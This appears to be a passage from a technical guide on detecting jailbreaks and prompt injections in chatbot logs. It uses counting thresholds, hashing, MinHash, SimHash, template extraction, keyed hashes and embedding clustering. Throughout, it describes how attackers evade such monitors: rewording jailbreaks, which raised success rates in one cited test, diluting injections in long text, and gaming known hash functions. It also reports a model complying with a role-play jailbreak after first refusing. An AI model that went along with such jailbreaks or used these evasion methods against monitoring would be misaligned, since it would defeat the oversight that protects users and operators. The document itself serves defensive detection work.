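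P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

With 1,000 users an hour, λ is 1. The sum in brackets is about 2.71 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of an alert in a given hour is 0.4%. With 10,000 users an hour, λ is 10 and the chance is 97%. Users behave the same way in both applications, so the difference comes entirely from the number of users.

If every hour in a week had this 0.4% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one from this greeting would be 46%. An application with 50 equally common phrases would produce more than four false alerts a day.

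The defender can choose an acceptable hourly chance of a false alert for each phrase and find the lowest threshold that meets it. The last column of this table uses a limit of 1 in 10,000, or about one false alert per phrase every 14 months.

| Users per hour | Expected senders (λ) | Chance of five or more | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 56% | 16 |
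| 10,000 | 10 | 97% | 25 |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 140 |

The threshold is roughly λ + 3.7√λ + 3. The square root of λ is the typical size of the random variation, and the factor of 3.7 comes from the limit of 1 in 10,000. Because random variation grows more slowly than traffic, 100 times as many users require a threshold only 20 times as high.

The defender should estimate λ separately for each text from its past counts, preferably at the same time of day. At 10,000 users an hour, applying a limit of 25 to every text would stop false alerts from the greeting, but it would also miss an attacker who sent a new jailbreak from 20 accounts. With separate estimates, the greeting would have a threshold of 25, while a text that hardly anyone had sent before would keep a threshold of five. If the expected number of senders is 0.01 an hour, the chance that five people independently send the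 text in the same hour is less than one in a trillion.

The Poisson calculation assumes that users act independently, which isn't true when a teacher tells 30 students to paste the same text. The distinct-user count then jumps to 30, even if the calculation gives that count a very low probability. A link in a newsletter can have the same effect. A Poisson threshold can therefore rule out coincidence, but people may still have an innocent reason to send the same text together.

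### Building an allowlist

Some of these cases are predictable enough to go on an allowlist, a list of hashes that the same-prompt alert ignores. Whenever developers release a suggested-prompt button, they can add the hash of its text. For other prompts, an analyst can review the texts that most often exceed the threshold and approve the harmless ones.

Exact matching is useful for an allowlist because adding an instruction to an approved greeting changes the hash, so the exemption no longer applies. Using an allowlist is also a reason to replace MD5 with SHA-256. An attacker could prepare two texts with the same MD5 hash, get the harmless one approved, and then send the other.

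A text can stay on the list for some time. In data from Chatbot Arena, a model-comparison website, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that many prompts recurred within a month and a substantial number recurred in later months. But long use alone is a poor reason to approve a text. The 11 largest jailbreak communities that Shen and colleagues studied lasted 208 days on average, so a program that automatically approved anything in use for a month could exempt popular jailbreaks.

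The exemption should also apply only to the distinct-user alert, because an attacker may send harmless text too. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning and attacks, ran decoy servers that looked like open language-model servers. Starting on December 28, 2025, two network addresses opened 80,469 sessions with them in 11 days. The most common prompts were "hi", sent 32,716 times, and a question about the number of US states, sent 27,778 times. GreyNoise thinks the sender wanted to find out which models would answer without setting off an alarm.

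Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the decoys, so every greeting was suspicious. In a real application, the same greeting would be on the allowlist. The volume from each address would still be obvious, but only if the defender kept counting allowlisted prompts.

### Copies, users, bursts and new texts

A five-user rule would miss the GreyNoise case because two addresses sent all the requests, but a count of requests would detect it immediately. Counting users instead of copies also changes the order of the jailbreaks in the WildChat table. Narotica had the most copies, but Do Anything Now had two and a half times as many users.

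In *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), Sumeet Singh and colleagues combined the two kinds of count to detect network worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. They looked for strings of bytes that were common in network traffic and also travelled between many different addresses. A worm's code comes from more addresses as it infects more machines, while every copy of a popular file on one server comes from the same address. This let a defender find a worm without knowing its code in advance.

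In a prompt log, the number of copies of a prompt corresponds to the worm detector's measure of how common a string is, and the number of distinct users corresponds to its count of sending addresses. The detector also counted receiving addresses. A single application has no equivalent, but a company that hosts many applications could count how many received the same text.

The comparison is limited because people can easily reword a jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, the most effective jailbreaks succeeded 47.7% of the time. After the researchers changed 10% of the words, the rate rose to 85.7%. OpenAI may have added a safeguard that recognised the original wording. If so, attackers had a reason to change the text even if they didn't know anyone was counting copies.

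Two other measures use time. A burst is a sudden rise above a text's usual rate, and novelty is how recently the text's hash first appeared in the log. Each measure is suited to detecting a different kind of attacker.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Attacker it can reveal | Attacker it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | Number of requests with the hash | A script that repeats one text from a few accounts | Many people who each send one copy |
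| Distinct-user count | Number of user IDs with the hash | People sharing a jailbreak, or one person with many accounts | A single account that sends thousands of copies |
| Burst | Requests or users this hour, divided by the usual number | A scripted campaign, or a rush after someone posts a jailbreak | A campaign that spreads its requests over weeks |
| Novelty | Time since the first request with the hash | People trying a newly published jailbreak | Someone using an old jailbreak that still works |

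Novelty alone is useless for detecting attacks, since most long prompts are new. It helps an analyst prioritize texts that have already met another criterion. A text sent by 12 users today and by none in the previous month deserves attention before one sent by 12 users every day since spring.

Counting addresses can also make one operation look like many. GreyNoise recorded a separate campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical signature in their web requests. GreyNoise concluded that the sender was using shared tools on rented servers, probably for security research. An analyst who finds one prompt from many addresses should check whether the requests share a signature before assuming that many people sent it.

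### Finding out why users sent the same text

When ten users send an identical long text, they almost certainly got it from the same place. The average jailbreak that Shen and colleagues collected had 555 tokens, or about 400 words, and two people won't write the same 400 words by accident. The source could be a jailbreak forum, but it could also be a teacher or a website with useful prompts.

The same collection had 13,735 ordinary prompts, nearly ten for every jailbreak, which suggests that repeated prompts often have an innocent source. One of the websites, AIPRM, supplied ready-made prompts through a browser extension with a million users, and only 25 of its 3,930 prompts were jailbreaks. If people copied every text in the collection equally often, about 9% of the repeated texts in a log would be jailbreaks. The true share depends on the application. A shared role-play text would be more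 suspicious in a translation app than in a general chatbot, because translation users have fewer reasons to paste a ready-made prompt.

An analyst can often tell whether repeated prompts are an attack by reading them. If the text looks harmless, account data may help. singhabhi's post includes a query that links failed security checks to failed sign-ins by the same user. An analyst could also look for failed sign-ins by the users in a same-prompt alert, because someone trying stolen passwords would probably have many, unlike a class of students. Anthropic used shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other account data to connect the accounts in its 2026 investigation.

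Anthropic's staff review suspicious groups before acting on them, because a group can include innocent users, such as people who clicked a company's summary button.

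## Near-copies and shared templates

Exact matching counts 200 copies of a jailbreak template as 200 different prompts if their payloads differ. To count them together, a defender needs a looser definition of "the same prompt". Looser definitions range from ignoring only details such as capitalization to ignoring the whole payload. The looser the definition, the larger the number of harmless prompts grouped with attacks.

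### Normalisation

The simplest way to match near-copies is to rewrite each message in a standard form before hashing it. Broder, Glassman and colleagues describe this for web pages in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*. They reduce each page to a sequence of words without formatting or capital letters and compute one value from it, so two pages that differ only in layout get the same value. An application can do the same with prompts, but any rewriting rule can also give the same hash to messages that mean different things.

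| Step | What it merges | What it may merge wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Use one Unicode form | Two ways of storing the letter é | 10² and 102, in the broader forms |
| Convert to lower case | "Ignore" and "IGNORE" | "US" and "us" |
| Reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space | The same text with different line breaks | Two Python programs with different indentation |
| Remove punctuation | Straight and curly quotation marks | 1.5 and 15 |
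| Remove invisible characters | A text and a copy that picked up hidden characters from a web page | A message and the same message with hidden text added |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent some characters in more than one way. An é takes two bytes in UTF-8 if it is a single character and three if the accent is separate. The normalization form NFC combines the letter and its accent, and is safe for almost any text. NFKC also replaces full-width letters and superscripts with ordinary characters, which removes some disguises but turns 10² into 102. Neither form changes curly quotation marks or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A developer can add a table that replaces lookalikes, but it would garble Russian text.

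Removing spaces completely would be a mistake because it can make different phrases look the same. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on this kind of matching, gives the example of a plane ready for "touch down" and a quarterback who scored a "touchdown".

Invisible characters need the most care. Some have a proper use, for example in Persian spelling and in emoji that combine several people. Others can carry text that a model can read but a person can't see. If the application deletes them, a message with a hidden instruction gets the same hash as the innocent message without it. The application should log how many invisible characters it removed from each message, so an analyst can look at the affected messages separately.

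The log should also keep the original prompt hash next to the normalised one, because an allowlist needs exact matching and new normalised hashes stop matching older ones whenever a developer changes a normalisation step. With both hashes logged, an analyst can match a published jailbreak to a logged prompt even if the two differ by a final line break, but the 200 payloads still produce 200 different hashes.

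### Overlapping word sequences

A program can find prompts that share most of their wording by splitting each prompt into short overlapping sequences of words and comparing the resulting sets. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* gives the example "a rose is a rose is a rose". Its eight words form five four-word sequences, but two of them repeat earlier ones, so the set contains three.

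The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Two prompts that start with the same 300-word template and end with different 12-word payloads each have 312 words and therefore 308 five-word sequences. Both prompts share the 296 sequences that lie entirely within the template. The other 12 in each prompt include at least one word of the payload. If none of these match, the two prompts together have 296 + 12 + 12 = 320 distinct sequences, and their similarity is 296/320, or 0.925.

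With a 20-word template and the same payloads, each prompt has 28 sequences and the two share 16. Their similarity is 16/40, or 0.40, even though both people used the whole template. For a template of *T* words followed by payloads of *p* words, the similarity is (*T* − 4) / (*T* − 4 + 2*p*). Short injections therefore have low similarity unless the payload is very short too. Putting the payload in the middle of the template lowers the similarity slightly, because it breaks the four sequences that would have crossed that point. The similarity for the long template is then 0.90.

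Rewording a template lowers the similarity more. Leskovec (2024) notes in lecture slides on data mining that changing a word affects only the sequences near it. With five-word sequences, however, one changed word can affect up to five of them. Suppose someone replaces 10% of a template's words at random, the proportion that made jailbreaks much more successful in the test by Shen and colleagues. Each five-word sequence then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of staying unchanged, and the similarity between the old and new versions is about 0.59 / (2 − 0.59), or 0.42.

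Two-word sequences would raise that figure to 0.68, but unrelated prompts share many two-word sequences, such as "of the". *Finding Similar Items* advises making the sequences long enough that any one of them is unlikely to appear in a given document. It measures length in characters, not words, and suggests five for emails and nine for long documents. For prompts, the developer has to try several lengths on the application's own traffic.

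Exact matching can miss many near-copies. Broder and others grouped 30 million web pages at a similarity of 0.5 and found 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million pages. In 2.1 million of the groups, all the pages were identical. The other 1.5 million groups included near-copies and held 7 million pages, more than half of the 12.3 million.

### MinHash and banding

A log of a million prompts has about half a trillion pairs. *Finding Similar Items* calculates that a laptop comparing one pair every microsecond would need almost six days to finish. MinHash makes each comparison faster, and banding avoids most comparisons.

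MinHash applies a hash function to every sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest result. It then repeats this with other hash functions. Here are two prompts with four sequences each, three of them shared, and three hash functions with made-up values:

| Sequence | In prompt 1 | In prompt 2 | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | 14 | 71 | 52 |
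| Q | Yes | Yes | 63 | 38 | 90 |
| R | Yes | Yes | 27 | 55 | 41 |
| S | Yes | No | 80 | 12 | 66 |
| T | No | Yes | 45 | 94 | 77 |
| Smallest in prompt 1 | | | 14 | 12 | 41 |
| Smallest in prompt 2 | | | 14 | 38 | 41 |

The two prompts' smallest values agree for functions 1 and 3. For any one function, each of the five sequences is equally likely to have the lowest value. The smallest values agree if that sequence is P, Q or R, which both prompts contain, and differ if it is S or T, which only one prompt contains. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/5, the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

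Three functions give a poor estimate, in this case 2/3. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes removing duplicates from a collection of Somali web pages, gives the typical error with *n* functions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the true similarity. With 100 functions, the error is about 0.03 for the pair with the long template and 0.05 for the pair with the short one.

Those 100 numbers take up 400 bytes at four bytes each. The application has to compute them when the request arrives, because the log keeps only the first 80 characters of the message.

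Banding divides the numbers into groups, for example 20 bands of five. The application hashes each band and logs the 20 results. Two prompts are a candidate pair if all five numbers match in at least one band. An analyst can find these pairs by grouping the log by band hash, much as the same-prompt rule groups by prompt hash.

For *b* bands of *r* numbers and a similarity of *s*, the chance of becoming a candidate pair follows in four steps:

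1. The prompts agree on all the numbers in a given band with probability *s*^*r*.
2. They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
3. They disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
4. They agree on at least one whole band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

*Finding Similar Items* calculates the result for 20 bands of five and similarities from 0.2 to 0.8. With 12-word payloads, each similarity corresponds to a specific template length.

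| Words in template | Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 28 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 40 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 60 | 0.70 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 99.96% |
| 300 | 0.925 | Almost 100% |

With a 19% chance for each pair, if 200 people use the 20-word template, each prompt forms a candidate pair with about 37 of the others on average. But the program then compares the candidates more carefully and discards pairs below a set similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* uses a limit of 0.8, as does *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines text collections for training language models. At that limit, all the pairs from the 20-word template would fail. With 12-word payloads, a template needs about 100 words for its pairs to pass.

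A defender who wants to find short injections can lower the limit and use more bands with fewer numbers in each. With 50 bands of two, a pair with a similarity of 0.40 is almost certain to become a candidate. But one in eight pairs with a similarity of only 0.05 also becomes a candidate, and the program has to check them all. Prompts of fewer than five words have no five-word sequences, so the application has to use the normalised hash for them instead.

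Broder and colleagues warn that their method offers limited security because it always samples documents the same way. Someone who knew the hash functions could test wording against them in advance. Choosing the functions at random and keeping them secret makes this harder. The application must then keep using the same functions, or new prompts won't match old ones.

### SimHash

SimHash reduces each prompt to a single 64-bit fingerprint. It hashes each feature of the text, such as a word or a sequence of words, and keeps a running total for each bit position. A 1 in a feature's hash adds the feature's weight to the total at that position, and a 0 subtracts it. Positive totals then become 1s in the fingerprint, and negative totals become 0s. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) reports a test of SimHash at Google on eight billion web pages.

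With three features of equal weight and only four bits, the calculation looks like this:

| Feature | Hash | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1011 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Q | 0010 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| R | 1100 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fingerprint | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing one feature in a prompt with 300 features changes each total by at most 2. Most totals are further from zero than that, so few bits change. The Hamming distance between two fingerprints is the number of bit positions at which they differ. SimHash is meant to keep this distance small for similar texts, whereas the MD5 values of "foo" with and without a line break differ at 63 positions.

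Manku and colleagues found it reasonable to treat two web pages as near-copies if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. That limit makes searching fast. If a program splits each fingerprint into four blocks of 16 bits, three differences can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly. In a log of a million prompts, looking up one block would return about 16 fingerprints to check.

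But a limit of three bits is too strict for templates. If all features have equal weight and each prompt shares a fraction *c* of its features with the other, the expected fraction of differing bits is arccos(*c*)/π. For the 300-word template, *c* is 296/308, so two prompts differ in about 6 of 64 bits on average, and a three-bit limit would catch only about one such pair in six. Prompts from the 20-word template differ in about 20 bits on average, compared with about 32 for unrelated prompts.

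Raising the limit to ten bits would catch roughly 97% of the pairs from the long template, but a million unrelated prompts would produce about 5,000 accidental matches even if their fingerprints were random. The search would also be slower, because it would need eleven blocks of five or six bits, and each lookup would return at least 16,000 fingerprints.

SimHash works much better on prompts with replaced words than on full paraphrases. In *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), SimHash's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks found, fell from 0.96 on replaced words to 0.77 on paraphrases.

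### Separating the template from the payload

MinHash and SimHash compare whole prompts, so they can miss a short template shared by prompts with long, different payloads. A defender can instead remove the payload and hash what remains. If 200 prompts use the same template, they will then all have the same hash, even if the template has only 20 words.

Tools that parse system logs work similarly. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, gives the example of a server that reports which port it is using. The parser turns every such line into `Jetty bound to port <*>` and stores the port number separately. Some parsers mask anything of a recognisable form, such as a word that contains a digit. The method in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) scores each position in a line, masks those that score above 0.3, and merges the lines that then look the same.

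This kind of masking works for prompts whose blanks contain names, addresses or numbers. For the company-summary links that Microsoft found, masking the company's name and web address should give prompts from the same template the same hash. If an application already replaces personal details with labels for privacy, some prompts from the same template will already match.

A jailbreak's payload is harder to mask because it can be any text of any length. If one prompt's payload has 9 words and another's has 14, the text after the payload shifts by five places, and comparing the prompts position by position fails. A program that already has a group of near-copies can align them and keep the words they all share. It needs several copies with different payloads, because it would mistake a payload shared by every copy for part of the template.

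A language model can split a single prompt into template and payload. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) asked a model to return the prompt with a placeholder in place of the payload, along with a copy of the payload, and report that it was 95% accurate. But counting also requires the templates to match byte for byte. If the model removes a comma from one prompt and leaves it in the next, the two hashes differ.

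*DeepParse* (2026), a log parser, avoids this by having a model write a list of masking rules once. An ordinary program then applies the rules to every line, so identical lines always get the same template. *DeepParse* says a model can't guarantee this when it parses each line itself, even at its least random setting. The method suits logs better than prompts, because a fixed list of rules can't describe every possible payload.

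*CelerLog* (2026), another log parser, asks the model only for the strings that vary. It checks that each string appears in the original line before masking it, and keeps the line unchanged if the model finds nothing or answers in the wrong format. If applied to prompts, this method would leave the template's wording as the user sent it.

The check also matters for security, because the extracting model reads text from attackers, which may contain instructions. With the check, an attacker who misleads the model can only make it mask the wrong part of the prompt. The developer should still reject a result that masks nearly everything, or unrelated prompts would share an almost empty template. *CelerLog* saves money by using the model only on groups with too few lines for statistics. An application could likewise group its prompts by fingerprint first and send the model only the remaining ones.

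### Counting a group

Once each prompt in the log has a group label, the same-prompt rule can use the label in place of the hash. It has to count distinct users across the whole group, because adding up the counts for each version can count the same person more than once. If five users sent one version of a jailbreak, four sent another, and two of these people sent both, the group has seven distinct users, not nine.

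A template hash can serve directly as the group label. MinHash and SimHash produce pairs of similar prompts, which the defender still has to group. This is difficult because resemblance is not transitive, as Broder points out. Each draft of a paper may be roughly the same as the one before, but the hundredth draft is probably very different from the first.

Suppose a jailbreak has three passages of equal length, and people revise it by dropping the first and adding a new one at the end. Version A contains passages 1, 2 and 3, version B contains 2, 3 and 4, and version C contains 3, 4 and 5. If we ignore the few sequences that cross between passages, A and B share two of four passages, so their similarity is 0.5, and the same is true of B and C. But A and C share only one of five passages, so their similarity is 0.2.

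Two different people send each version of the prompt. The program matches prompts with a similarity score of 0.5 or above, and an alert requires five users in the same group. The rule for grouping matched prompts therefore determines whether the defender gets an alert.

| Grouping rule | Groups | Users in each | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A; B; C | 2, 2, 2 | No |
| Link all matching pairs | A, B and C | 6 | Yes |
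| Compare with the group's first member, when A comes first | A and B; C | 4, 2 | No |
| Compare with the group's first member, when B comes first | A, B and C | 6 | Yes |
| Require every pair in the group to match | A and B; C | 4, 2 | No |

Broder and colleagues linked all matching pairs and treated everything connected by a chain of links as one group. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* does the same. The order of the prompts doesn't affect the result, but if A matches B and B matches C, then A and C end up in the same group even if they don't match each other. This is known as chaining. Broder also describes comparing each new document with one representative of each group, such as its first member. This is quicker and prevents long chains, but the same requests could trigger an alert in one order but not another.

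A stricter similarity limit keeps prompts linked by a chain of matches more alike. Broder notes that 1 minus the resemblance behaves like a distance, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A matches B at 0.8 and B matches C at 0.8, each distance is at most 0.2, so A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.6. At a limit of 0.5, prompts two links apart may have nothing in common, whereas at 0.8 this can't happen in fewer than five links.

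For an alert, linking all pairs is probably the better rule, because people who share a jailbreak also revise it. It works best over a short period, such as a day, because the chain has little time to grow. An analyst should then read several prompts from the group. The choice of rule also affects research results, since linking all pairs could have given Shen and colleagues fewer, larger communities of jailbreaks.

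### False merges and diluted text

A single message can join two unrelated groups. If a user pastes a harmless 300-word form and a 300-word jailbreak into one prompt, that prompt has a similarity of about 0.5 to each. Linking every pair with a similarity above 0.4 would then put everyone who used the form in the same group as everyone who used the jailbreak.

Long shared documents cause a different kind of false merge. Suppose two employees paste the same 3,000-word report, and one adds a 12-word request for a summary while the other adds a 12-word injection. Their prompts have a similarity of 0.99, higher than the 0.925 between the two jailbreaks from the long template.

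Broder and colleagues ignored any sequence that occurred in more than 1,000 documents. Nearly all such sequences came from automatic page generation, and they could make unrelated pages look alike. Prompt logs also contain repeated standard text, such as email footers and forms. But a popular jailbreak could also appear in more than 1,000 prompts, and the same rule would then remove it from the comparison. It is safer to exclude only text that an analyst has read and approved.

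Looser matching raises the counts of innocent templates as well as malicious ones. Two prompts that share a 300-word template from a prompt website also have a similarity of 0.925 when their 12-word payloads differ. The alert thresholds therefore have to rise. If normalisation merges five versions of a greeting, each with ten expected senders an hour, the group has 50 expected senders an hour. Limiting false alerts to one in 10,000 hours then requires a threshold of about 80 users instead of 25.

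False merges do more harm in security than in deduplicating document collections, the task for which researchers developed these methods. *SomaliWeb v1* removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents as near-copies. If it removed some of them by mistake, the collection is slightly smaller than it should be. A security team that acts against a whole group may suspend people who only pasted a form, and one that allowlists a whole group may exempt an attack. A defender can avoid much of this harm by using loose groups to find suspicious text and exact hashes to decide what to block or approve.

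Harmless text around an injection can also prevent a match. If two prompts share a 20-word injection and each also contains 500 words of unrelated text, their similarity falls to about 0.02, and MinHash with 20 bands of five will almost never pair them. Attackers don't have to add this text deliberately, since an injection in a long email or web page already has plenty of harmless text around it.

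Once the injection is known, the defender can use what Broder calls containment, the share of one text's sequences that also appear in another:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

If A is the injection and B is the whole prompt, all 16 of the injection's sequences appear in the prompt, so the containment is 1 however much other text there is. Broder warns that estimates from small samples are unreliable when one text is much shorter than the other. The program should therefore look for all 16 sequences in the full prompt, so it has to run the check when the request arrives or keep the text.

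To look for an unknown injection, the defender could count how many users sent each five-word sequence, much as the worm detector counted the addresses that sent each string of bytes. Sixteen overlapping sequences that suddenly appeared in prompts from 30 users would stand out even if the rest of each prompt was different. Ordinary phrases also recur, so the defender would need to know how often each sequence usually appears. Each 500-word prompt would also add about 500 hashes to the log.

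## Matching by meaning while keeping prompts private

Comparing wording misses a jailbreak that someone has rewritten in entirely new words. A defender can look for prompts with similar meanings instead, but the application then has to store data that reveals more about each message than a hash does. Most messages come from innocent users, and some contain medical details, salaries or company plans.

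Singh and Nagdev recommend hashing partly to protect such content, writing that it lets Sentinel find repeated attacks "without ever storing the actual prompt content". But their log also stores the start of each message, and anyone who can guess a whole message can use its hash to confirm the guess.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

Suppose an employee types "Write a polite email to my manager asking for two weeks of leave because I have" and then the name of an illness. The quoted words and the space after them take up exactly 80 characters, so the prompt sample in the log contains everything except the illness. Someone who can read the log can add each of 10,000 illnesses to the sample, hash the results and look for the one that matches the logged hash. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes a second, so this takes a hundredth of a second. The same record contains the user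 ID, so the match shows who is ill.

The sample alone would not reveal the illness, and someone with only the hash would have to guess the whole sentence. If a message has 80 characters or fewer, the sample contains all of it, so no guessing is needed. A hash protects a long, original message much better, since nobody can list everything a person might have written.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, has dealt with companies that relied on hashing for privacy. Its *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) tells companies not to treat hashed personal information as anonymous. FTC staff say that a computer can now recover a hashed Social Security number in seconds. These numbers have nine digits, so there are only a billion to try.

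The FTC alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. A company that already has a list of addresses can do this by hashing each one and comparing the results. In another case, Nomi tracked shoppers by hashing an identifier from their phones. Each phone had the same hash on every visit, so Nomi could recognise it without reversing the hash. The FTC's staff add that hash functions have valid uses in security, so they are objecting to the claim that hashed data is anonymous.

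The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, are more conditional. They treat data as anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and recognise that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The EDPB is taking comments on the draft until October 30. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three tests: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to a record elsewhere or draw a specific inference from it.

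A prompt log with user IDs fails the first two tests, since analysts use it to find particular accounts. Removing the IDs before sharing the hashes could change the answer for the recipient. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be anonymous for a recipient but personal data for the organisation that can still identify people. But removing the IDs may not be enough, because a recipient who guesses a message containing a name can confirm the guess from an ordinary hash.

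### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so that only someone with the key can compute the hash of a guess. The standard method is called HMAC:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *m*))

H is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, *m* is the prompt, and *K* is the key, padded to the length of one block. The constants *a* and *b* are public. The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The inner hash mixes the key with the prompt, and the outer hash mixes the key with the result. In Python, the developer can replace the MD5 function with one line:

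```
hmac.new(key, prompt.encode("utf-8"), hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
```

Identical prompts still have identical hashes under the same key, so the five-user rule works as before. If the key is 256 random bits, nobody can find it by trying every possibility.

Websites add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and store the salt beside the hash. If an application used a new salt for every prompt, 200 copies of a jailbreak would have 200 different hashes. A single salt would keep the counts correct, but anyone who found it in the log or the source code could hash guessed prompts and look for matches. Counting therefore needs one secret key for many records, stored away from the log.

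| What a person can use | With an ordinary hash | With a keyed hash |
|---|---|---|
| The log | Can test any guess | Can only see which prompts match |
| The log and the chatbot | Can test any guess | Can send a guess to the chatbot and look up its hash |
| The log and the key | Can test any guess | Can test any guess |

The second row describes an ordinary employee with access to the log. The employee could still recover the illness in the example, but only by sending up to 10,000 messages through the application. Sending all 10,000 would take more than eight hours at 20 requests a minute, the limit in Singh and Nagdev's code, and would leave thousands of records under the employee's own account.

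A keyed hash doesn't hide repetition. The most common hash in a chatbot's log probably represents a greeting, and if 12 people in one department send the same prompt, their matching hashes still connect them.

Keys also make searching harder. To look for a newly published jailbreak, an analyst has to send the text to whichever system holds the key to be hashed. Changing the key, like changing the hash function, restarts the counts unless the application logs both versions for a couple of weeks. Deleting the old key afterwards prevents anyone from testing guesses against old records, but it also prevents the security team from searching them for a known attack.

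The prompt sample needs separate protection, because a keyed hash can't protect text stored next to it in readable form. An application could encrypt each message, keep it in a separate store for a day, and let an analyst open it only if five users have sent messages with the same hash. The employee's request for leave would then be deleted unread. The rule would still expose some confidential text, such as a report that five colleagues pasted without changes. Other security tools may also keep copies of prompts. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a setting that controls whether security alerts include suspicious passages from prompts and responses.

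Two organisations with different keys can't compare their hashes, since the same jailbreak has a different hash in each log. If they share a key, employees with the key at either one can test guesses about what the other's users typed, and a leak of the key exposes both logs. They can avoid this by exchanging the text of confirmed attacks, which each organisation hashes with its own key and looks up in its own log. This works well for jailbreaks that are already public, but a private one may contain a customer's data. A reworded copy of either kind will still have a different hash.

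### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model computes several hundred or several thousand numbers for each prompt, and a program compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The numerator is the two lists multiplied position by position and summed, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The value is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and is lower for texts with less in common.

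"Give me a short summary of this article" and "What are the main points of the piece?" share no five-word sequence, so their Jaccard similarity is zero, but their embeddings should still be close. Developers train embedding models on pairs of texts with related meanings, so that each pair gets similar numbers and unrelated texts get different ones. After enough examples, the model can also place new paraphrases near each other.

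But embeddings can also be close because the prompts share a topic or style. A teacher's question about how role-play jailbreaks work may have an embedding near that of a real role-play jailbreak. A 20-word injection in a 500-word email probably has little effect on an embedding of the whole email. Embedding each paragraph separately reduces this problem but requires storing many more embeddings.

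Embeddings reveal more than hashes because they preserve meaning. Gill and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers reconstructed text from its embedding. An attacker can compute embeddings for millions of ordinary sentences with the same model, then train a second model to reconstruct each sentence from its embedding. When applied to stolen embeddings, the second model may produce text that is worded differently from the original but still names an illness or company mentioned in it.

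Embeddings also make prompts easier to guess. A nearly correct guess has a high similarity to the original, so a program can keep improving it, whereas with a hash, a guess that is wrong by one letter looks no better than random text. A secret hashing key doesn't help here, because comparing meanings requires keeping similar texts close together.

### Clustering conversations for human review

If a security team can read the conversations, embeddings can help it decide which to read first. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that maps a large chat dataset so that people can search it for unknown jailbreaks.

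The reviewer chooses a filter, such as English conversations with GPT-4 in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged content. The program joins all the user's messages in each conversation and computes one embedding for the combined text. It then plots the embeddings as points on a flat map, where nearby points usually represent similar conversations. It also places 666 known jailbreaks on the map and labels dense areas with their most distinctive words.

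A coloured border shows the attack success rate in each area. The program counts an attack as successful if the moderation system flagged at least one of the model's responses. Reviewers can select an area, open a conversation and compare each message with the five most similar known jailbreaks.

Jin and colleagues report two searches by experts. In the first, the expert filtered the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 399. One area of the map contained 28 conversations, 25 of which had a flagged response. Many began with similar words, and the expert found a jailbreak unlike the 666 known ones. An internet search showed that other researchers had already documented it.

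The second expert filtered WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content, which left 503. In one, the user sent a role-play jailbreak, got a refusal, and sent the same message again, and the model complied. The message shared no long passage with any known jailbreak, but similarity scores showed that it was related to some of them.

These cases show that embeddings can lead people to unfamiliar attacks. But in both areas many conversations had similar openings, so grouping conversations by their first 80 characters might have found them too. The program also doesn't count distinct users, so one person could have written all 28 conversations in the first area.

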